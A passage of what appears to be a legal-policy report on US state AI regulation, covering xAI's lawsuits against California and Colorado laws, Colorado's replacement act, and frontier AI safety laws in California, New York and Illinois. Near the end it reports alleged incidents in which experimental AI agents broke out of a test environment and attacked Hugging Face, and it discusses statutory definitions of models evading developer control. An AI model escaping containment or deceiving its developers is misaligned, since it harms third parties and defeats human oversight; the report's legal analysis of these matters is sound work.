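| Taking of trade secrets | State cannot make xAI publish the secret details without paying | Laws that let companies redact secrets are mostly safe |
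| Too vague | Blocked until the state clarifies it | Small, because the defect lies in this law's wording |

Strict scrutiny would be the most damaging outcome for AI regulation. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes how such a ruling could threaten laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. The title overstates the danger, since a Ninth Circuit ruling binds federal courts only in the western states it covers. Judges in New York and Illinois could disagree, though companies there would certainly cite it. A trade-secrets ruling would affect other laws less, even within California, because the state's frontier law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

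### Do the summaries tell anyone much?

A published summary can meet a legal requirement and still disclose very little. In July 2026, xAI filled in a similar form required by the European Union, its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). To report the size of its training data, it ticked the top box in each category: more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named none of the website domains it had copied, though the form asked for the most relevant ones, and instead listed types of site, such as "community sites" and "region-specific portals".

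Some of the answers are useful. xAI discloses that it may train on conversations with Grok, depending on privacy settings, and that it uses synthetic data made by its own models. But Bernal's hypothetical patient would not find out whether Grok 4.5 had trained on medical journals. Popular AI notes that an illustrator checking whether Grok trained on a particular drawing could at best hope to find a dataset's name and collection period in a California summary, because AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

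The European form weakens xAI's trade-secrets claim. It requires much of the same information as AB 2013, including how the company filters data, and xAI completed it without naming any valuable source. But xAI's vague answers also support its speech claim under *Central Hudson*, because a summary that names no sources may not help consumers much.

California could ask for more detail through official guidance, for instance by requiring developers to name their largest sources. That would make the summaries more useful and help the state's case under *Central Hudson*. But it would also give xAI a specific secret to describe to the court, which its takings claim lacked in March.

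## Colorado's AI Act, from passage to replacement

Five weeks after a judge refused to block California's training-data law, xAI sued over a much larger Colorado law, SB 24-205. Often called the Colorado AI Act, it was the first broad state law on companies' use of AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 and immediately asked legislators to improve it. They postponed it in 2025 and passed a replacement in May 2026. By then, the state had not enforced any of it, and no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional.

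### What the 2024 Act required

The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists consequential decisions as those about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome, so a résumé score that a manager consulted before choosing whom to interview would usually count.

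The Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Differential treatment means using the trait itself to decide, while differential impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, as when a hiring tool marks down applicants for gaps in employment and so rejects more mothers.

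Deployers also had more specific duties, including these:

- **Risk program:** maintain a policy for finding and reducing discrimination, and keep it up to date.
- **Impact assessment:** at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system, write an analysis of its purpose, its data, its performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk.
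- **Notices to consumers:** tell people before the decision that AI is involved. After an adverse decision, give the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.
- **Notice to the attorney general:** report within 90 days of discovering that a system has caused discrimination.

Developers had to give deployers documentation on training data, known limitations and tests for discrimination. Like most deployers, they had to publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination. They also had to warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Companies could keep trade secrets out of these disclosures. If a company met all its requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Only the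 attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### A governor who wanted changes

The legislature passed the Act quickly. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced it on April 10, 2024, and a committee first took it up on April 24, two weeks before the session ended, according to Hall Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024). Governor Polis signed it on May 17 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, National Law Review reported. He was concerned that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation. Four weeks later Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, jointly announced that they wanted to revise it.

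xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) collects these statements and the ones that followed. In May 2025, as another session was ending without amendments, Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet and others asked for a delay until January 2027. In August Weiser called the bill "really problematic". Polis convened a special session that month, but legislators could agree only to move the effective date to June 30, 2026.

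In March 2026 Polis released a plan for a new law. It dropped the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and focused on telling consumers when companies used AI to make decisions about them.

### The lawsuit and the order of April 27

xAI filed suit in Colorado's federal district court on April 9, 2026. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join on xAI's side, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 had already accused the Act of forcing AI models to "produce false results", as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, recount. The same order set up the department's AI Litigation Task Force. The court allowed the intervention, according to Barnes & Thornburg's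 *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

Also on April 24, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines and cancel a hearing, because legislators might soon replace the Act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. Reports that a judge struck down or blocked the Act are misleading. Both sides wanted the pause, and xAI had not yet filed for a preliminary injunction, which would have required the court to weigh the company's arguments.

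Under the order, the state cannot investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after a future ruling on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Bloomberg Government describes the whole law as unenforced, but Cooper and colleagues describe a promise not to enforce it against xAI. The order also gave xAI 28 days to file a motion or an amended complaint once Colorado issued final rules or passed a new law.

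### Speech, vagueness and commerce

xAI's first claim is that the Act would force it to change what Grok says. The definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado was therefore punishing differences in treatment that it disliked and allowing ones that it favored, and was making developers build that view into their models. It cites *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

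The best reply to xAI is that the Act regulated decisions, not opinions. A developer's duty of care covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system, so Grok's answer to a student's question about racial justice would not matter. The Act also reached only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which limited it to discrimination that other laws already forbid. xAI itself argues that Grok is covered because recruiters screen résumés with it and mortgage brokers use it in underwriting, and a rule against bias in that kind of screening is very different from a rule about wedding websites.

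Colorado could also cite a clause saying that the Act imposed no duty that would adversely affect anyone's freedom of speech. That would not help much, because a company can't know in advance which duties the clause cancels, and a judge would still have to decide whether each duty violates the First Amendment.

The disclosure duties were more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the duty of care. A developer has to make predictions about a divisive subject to publish a statement on managing "reasonably foreseeable" discrimination, and the Ninth Circuit later objected to both features in California's climate-risk reports. That ruling would not bind judges in Colorado, which is in a different circuit. The state could also defend the documents that developers give to their business customers as ordinary commercial speech, similar to an instruction manual, but that defense is weaker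 for the statement on a public website.

xAI's vagueness claim attacks the terms "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", and the attorney general's power to fill in their meaning by rule. The Act defined the first two at length. Courts have interpreted anti-discrimination law for decades, and reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The presumption of reasonable care also gave companies a list of steps to follow, much like the safe harbor that helped Texas's app store law. All this is much more definite than the "materially detrimental" uses of data in California's design code. "Historical discrimination" had no definition, but it appeared only in the exemption. The broad test for a substantial factor would probably have caused companies more trouble, since an employer may not know whether a manager took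 a score into account.

xAI argues that the Act violated the Commerce Clause by regulating conduct outside Colorado, because it protected Colorado residents wherever the AI system ran. xAI is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no office in Colorado. But the Act applied only to those doing business in Colorado, which xAI admits it does, and it treated local and out-of-state companies alike.

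### The equal protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause bars states from treating people unequally without enough justification, and courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race. The Justice Department argues under this clause that the Act compelled discrimination and also authorized it.

The department's first argument is that liability for unintended impact would lead companies to discriminate intentionally. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The department worries that the lender would adjust the scores by race to avoid liability. Colorado could respond that the Act required reasonable care, not equal approval rates. The lender could stop using a factor that does little to predict repayment, such as the applicant's high school, without knowing anyone's race. Adding points for Black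 applicants could itself be unlawful differential treatment under the Act.

This argument would apply far beyond AI, because federal employment law has held employers liable for unintended disparate impact since the 1970s. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such rules are consistent with equal protection, so a judge could not dismiss the argument as frivolous.

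The argument that the Act authorized discrimination relies on a provision that, according to the Justice Department, exempted companies from liability for certain kinds of discrimination meant to advance "diversity". xAI adds that legislators made no findings about the discrimination they were trying to prevent. This would matter under strict scrutiny because the state would need evidence of a compelling interest.

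The Act's text gives Colorado a good defense of the exemption. The exemption only took certain uses outside the Act's own definition of algorithmic discrimination. Under another clause, the Act did not affect any right or claim available under other law, so discrimination that was already illegal remained illegal. The exemption also covered widening a pool, for example by using AI to find more engineering applicants at women's colleges, and did not mention choosing among the people in it. Still, it excused some uses of AI because of their racial purpose, and the current Supreme Court is suspicious of such rules.

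If a judge found the exemption unconstitutional, the case might depend on severability, meaning whether the court could strike the exemption and keep the rest of the Act. The rest would work well without it, so xAI could win its clearest constitutional point and then face a slightly stricter law.

### What the replacement kept and dropped

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Seven Republican senators cosponsored the bill, whereas the 2024 bill had only Democratic sponsors. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", which it defines without mentioning AI. Any software that uses personal data and computation to score or rank people can qualify, even if it only applies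 an old statistical formula.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | AI is capable of changing the outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Decisions covered | Eight areas | The same, without legal services; most health providers exempt except as employers |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
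| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public statements on managing risk | Required | Dropped |
| Diversity exemption | Included | Dropped |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, tests for bias | Uses, data, limitations, instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
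| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons and AI's role | Description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable, with standards for the reviewer |
| Time to fix violations | Defense for companies that find and fix their own | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
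| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Suppose a Denver landlord rejects a woman's rental application because screening software gave her a low score. Under the replacement law, she learns within 30 days that software played a part. She can ask what kinds of data it used, and if she finds that it counted somebody else's eviction against her, she can have the record corrected and request a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the score. But the landlord and the software's developer no longer have to check whether it scores disabled tenants lower as a group, a pattern the woman is unlikely to notice from a single rejection.

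Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, say that Colorado "watered down" the law, while PYMNTS (2026) takes the opposite view in its headline, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*. "Watered down" is the more accurate description of the law's protections against discrimination, because the replacement removed every duty to look for it. The rights of rejected applicants changed less. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new, but the 2024 Act already provided it on appeal. The replacement defines human review better but gives companies broader grounds for refusing it.

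The statute also no longer requires an explanation to include the principal reasons for a decision. Yet people whom automated systems turn down "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to a statement in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general's rules could restore some of this detail.

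The new law may be tougher on developers in one respect. It confirms that they can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when a customer uses their product as intended, and it divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A contract cannot shift that liability from one to the other. But victims still have to find out about the discrimination and sue, and the new law gives them no new right to sue. The state will also have few people looking for violations. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's office in the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

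### Where the lawsuit and the rules stand

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that xAI's suit was continuing. The 28 days that the court gave xAI after a replacement passed would have run out in June, but it is unclear whether xAI has challenged the new law. It would have less to attack without the duty to prevent discrimination and the diversity exemption, which were the basis of its equal protection claim and much of its speech claim.

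The old Act may have remained law after Polis signed its replacement. Read literally, SB 26-189 repeals the 2024 text only on January 1, 2027, when most of the new law takes effect. On that reading, the old duties came into force on June 30, 2026, and are still law, though unenforced because of the April order. Levi and Ghaemmaghami treat the Act as repealed before it took effect, and the practical difference is small as long as enforcement stays paused. But if Cooper and colleagues are right that Weiser's promise covers only xAI, other companies have been relying on his choice not to enforce the Act.

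Weiser must adopt rules for the new law by January 1. His office published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, when the rules were not yet final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The Chamber also objected that the draft presumes too readily that a system has influenced a decision. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

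The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber replied that the statement binds no one. The Chamber has a point, particularly since Attorney General Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will do nearly all the enforcing.

### Virginia's veto and Texas's narrower law

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in 2025. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, arguing that it would drive away jobs and investment, burden small companies and duplicate existing laws on discrimination and privacy. Polis had a similar worry about innovation when he signed Colorado's bill in May 2024, but he counted on legislators to fix it later.

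In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a bill with Colorado-style duties, including impact assessments. A narrower version, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), became law in June 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A Texas employer whose hiring tool unintentionally rejects more women than men would not violate the act. The intent requirement also avoids the Justice Department's argument that a state is pushing companies to balance their results by race. But it excludes the kind of discrimination that automated systems are most likely to produce, since developers seldom set out to make a biased product.

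### Why Colorado changed course

Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the replacement was probably a response to xAI's suit and to federal opposition. The timing only partly supports this, because Polis published the main ideas of the new law in March 2026, before xAI sued, and he and Weiser had been asking for changes since 2024. Virginia and Texas turned away from the same model without a lawsuit.

The suit may still have affected the final negotiations. Legislators introduced the replacement a week after the Justice Department intervened and passed it within about two weeks. But Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" on a subject this complex. The June 30 deadline also gave legislators a strong reason to finish even without the suit. The pause probably weakened the bargaining position of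 the Act's defenders, because companies no longer had to fear enforcement on June 30 if the talks failed.

Trump's order naming Colorado also came late, 18 months after state leaders first jointly called for revising the law. But it preceded Polis's March plan, so it could have influenced how much the plan dropped. For instance, the plan removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination, which addressed the federal complaint more directly than it addressed Polis's original worry about a patchwork of state rules.

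Industry lobbying is harder to separate from the governor's doubts, since companies and the governor both called for lighter duties. BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) is a software trade group's marked-up copy of the Act, dated December 2024 and posted on the legislature's website. The ACLU of Colorado and a teachers' union also wanted to amend the original bill, as did the security company ADT, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 2025, lobbyists tried twice to get the Act rewritten, but even with the governor on their side they obtained only a delay.

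Polis's doubts and industry's opposition together look like the main cause of the act's replacement. They came first, continued throughout, and are reflected in the new law. The lawsuit and the Trump administration probably made the final deal easier to reach and may have weakened it. All of these had time to affect the outcome because legislators had originally set the start date more than 20 months after the signing and then postponed it.

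## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California moved from conduct duties to disclosure duties before Colorado did, though on a different subject, the risk that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could help cause a disaster such as a biological attack. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such disasters, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they handle these risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that take the same approach.

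### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensively modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a poorly supervised model also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

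The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

- **Before training:** secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The developer also had to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control.
- **Before release or commercial use:** test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.
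- **After release:** hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report, send the attorney general an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, so a developer that followed a weak protocol could still break the law.

The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could reach $100 million.

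### The arguments and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said that legislators usually wait for a technology to do harm before they act. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks up to and including human extinction.

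Supporters also argued that the bill required little that was new. Wiener said it would codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes the protocol fairly but omits the release ban and the state's power to challenge a policy as inadequate.

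OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. Developers that let anyone download their models were also worried because the bill's duties extended to copies that other people had modified cheaply. A company would have had to consider what strangers might do with a model it no longer controlled.

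Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He was open to state regulation, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

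The governor's objections do not explain the law that followed. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focuses even more on large companies. Its duties also do not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The main change was to what developers had to do, which fits the companies' objections better than the governor's. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

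Newsom's request for evidence had some effect. After the veto, he recruited outside experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53 adopts key elements of their report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

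### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

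| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any that trained a covered model | All frontier developers for some duties; revenue above $500 million for most |
| Written safety document | Protocol whose protections satisfy reasonable care | Framework describing the developer's approach to ten topics |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required |
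| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year | Framework describes any use of outside assessors |
| Risk assessments | Sent to the attorney general | Summaries published with each new model |
| Risks from internal use | Safeguards required, except for training and evaluation | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
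| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud computing providers | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 still regulates conduct in one important way, because a large developer must follow its own framework and can be penalized if it does not. But the developer decides what the framework commits it to. If a framework rules out releasing any model that gives expert help with biological weapons until outside specialists have tested the safeguards, skipping those tests would be illegal. If it says only that the company will consider outside testing, the same release would be legal. A developer can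 also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The state thus lost the power to judge a developer's precautions inadequate. It also lost its means of acting before anyone is hurt, because SB 53 provides for penalties but not for a court order to stop a release. Losing the shutdown duty may have mattered least, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can usually turn it off, though a legal duty would have made it plan how to do so. The loss of annual audits matters more, because without them the state depends largely on companies and whistleblowers to learn whether developers follow their frameworks.

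SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so a person injured by a carelessly built model could still sue for negligence. In some ways, SB 53 is stronger than the vetoed bill, SB 1047. Developers must publish a summary of the risk assessment for each new model and regularly report to the state on models they use only internally. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 prohibited false statements about a protocol only if they violated some other state law.

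SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about new models and report critical incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. If a startup with $100 million in revenue trained a frontier model and hid a critical incident, the attorney general would have to rely on another law to penalize it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have required transparency and incident reports and barred the release of models that posed certain risks. That ban kept a central conduct duty of SB 1047, although the bill dropped some of SB 1047's liability provisions.

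Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted by mid-October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, as CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) noted. She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. New York governors often use such agreements to change a bill without vetoing it. The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53:

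- They removed the ban on risky releases.
- They replaced a test based on a developer's spending on computing power with California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.
- They created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

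New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state has opened registration for these developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for reporting. Under New York's shorter deadline, developers will probably have to report an incident before they understand its cause, but while the state may still be able to help limit the damage.

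New York and California reached similar results in different ways. The prospect of a veto gave Hochul enough leverage to rewrite the bill without vetoing it. Counting only vetoes and court orders would miss this kind of weakening.

### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois went further than California and New York by bringing back a form of audit. SB 315 builds on their laws and adds annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their own policies. Legislators supported the bill almost unanimously, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported, even though President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI. The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

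The Illinois auditor's job is narrower than it would have been under SB 1047, the vetoed bill that would have had auditors check compliance with all of a developer's safety duties, including reasonable care. An Illinois auditor who finds that a company has carefully followed a vague policy will have nothing to object to. But because an auditor will check each promise, companies have to write promises they can prove they kept. This might make their frameworks more precise, or it might make them more cautious, with fewer promises.

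Policy analysts across the spectrum now accept the disclosure model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology.

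### Lawsuits and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. xAI, the developer most willing to sue, challenged the training-data law instead. The Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but in mid-June ABC News reported no sign that the White House had filed its own suit against a state's AI law. Large developers have little to gain from suing because they already publish frameworks, the penalties are small for them, and challenging a safety law would be bad publicity.

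There is also no sign yet of a penalty under SB 53. The nearest thing to enforcement is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

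The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other statutes. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. But the older laws let the state seek an injunction, which SB 53 does not provide.

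The attack also exposes a weakness in SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a cyberattack injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer generally has to report it only if, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the July attack did not meet this definition. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any failure of their controls, or any autonomous behavior that a user had not requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A breakout by hundreds of agents fits that wording much more easily.

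SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, however. Its ban on risky uses exempted reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. The duties it placed on developers before training, including protecting against unauthorized access and misuse, would have been more relevant.

On November 12, four nonprofits also sued five leading developers to stop them from developing systems that the groups say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so private groups need other legal grounds.

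### Would SB 53 survive a First Amendment challenge?

A developer could still sue, and every large developer has the same duties, which makes a facial challenge easier. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, predicts that the federal government will attack SB 53 as compelled speech and that states will answer that the law regulates conduct, with only incidental effects on speech. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling is preliminary, but it is the best recent guide to how judges in California would treat the argument. The court let the state require companies to disclose facts about their own operations, but blocked it from requiring predictions and value judgments on a contested subject.

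**Protecting whistleblowers** is the safest of the five duties. A rule against firing or silencing an employee regulates conduct and protects the employee's speech. The developer has to say very little. It must tell covered employees about their rights, for example with a workplace notice like the minimum-wage posters employers already put up.

An incident report gives the date, a short description, whether the model was in internal use, and why the event qualifies as a critical incident. Almost all of this is past fact about the company's own systems, but explaining why an event qualifies can take some judgment, especially if it depends on whether the model increased catastrophic risk.

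Incident reports are not fully comparable to emissions reports. The court treated emissions reports as commercial speech partly because they inform investors, but incident reports are confidential and inform no investor or customer. Confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting duty either, since the Ninth Circuit blocked the confidential risk reports required by California's children's design code. California would do better to rely on *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a requirement that drug manufacturers report to a state agency.

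**Avoiding false statements.** SB 53's ban on false statements restricts speech instead of compelling it, so the climate ruling is less relevant. Governments can ban false or misleading advertising, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that speech loses protection just because it is false. The state can probably punish a developer for falsely claiming that outside experts tested every model before release, because that is a checkable statement about its product. The ban also covers statements about catastrophic risk generally, which could include a chief executive's newspaper article arguing that the company's models could never escape human control. That argument is partly an opinion about the future. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should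 protect most such opinions, though a court could still limit the ban to commercial statements.

**Publishing a framework.** Much of a framework is factual, such as who approves a release and how the company protects its models from theft. A challenger would compare SB 53 to AB 587, which made social media companies describe their policies in the state's own categories. Similarly, under SB 53, even a developer that thinks runaway AI is science fiction must explain how it assesses the risk of a model evading control. But SB 53 defines the risks it covers by deaths, injuries and property damage, which are much less ideological than extremism or misinformation. Developers also set their own thresholds and describe their own products rather than their opinions of other people's speech.

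The state can also argue that the duty to publish is secondary to a duty to act safely. It can require a company to have safety procedures, as it does for factories, and publication lets outsiders see what those procedures are. This argument is strongest for the parts of the framework that the company must carry out, but it does not explain why the company must disclose them to the public instead of to a regulator.

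The duty to summarize risk assessments is the most vulnerable. With each new model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Test scores are facts. If the developer reports that a model answered 60% of the questions on a virology exam, anyone with access to the model and the exam can check. But the developer's conclusion that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable is both a prediction and a value judgment, and that combination caused trouble for California's climate-risk reports.

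California has some good replies. The summaries come out no later than the product, and customers can use them to decide whether to buy it, so they are much more closely tied to a sale than a climate report is. The forecasts are about what the company's own product can do, not future legislation or the company's reputation. Federal law already requires a forecast from many chemical plants, which must submit risk plans that include a worst-case accident. A court might accept this comparison, but the federal government actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS describes, so a judge may regard the risks of AI as politically contested too.

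If a court did apply strict scrutiny, preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest. But the judges in the climate case counted direct limits on emissions as a less restrictive option, and a developer could similarly argue that California should regulate dangerous models directly, as SB 1047 would have done. A developer might be reluctant to make this argument, because direct regulation would cost it far more.

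### The voluntary frameworks argument

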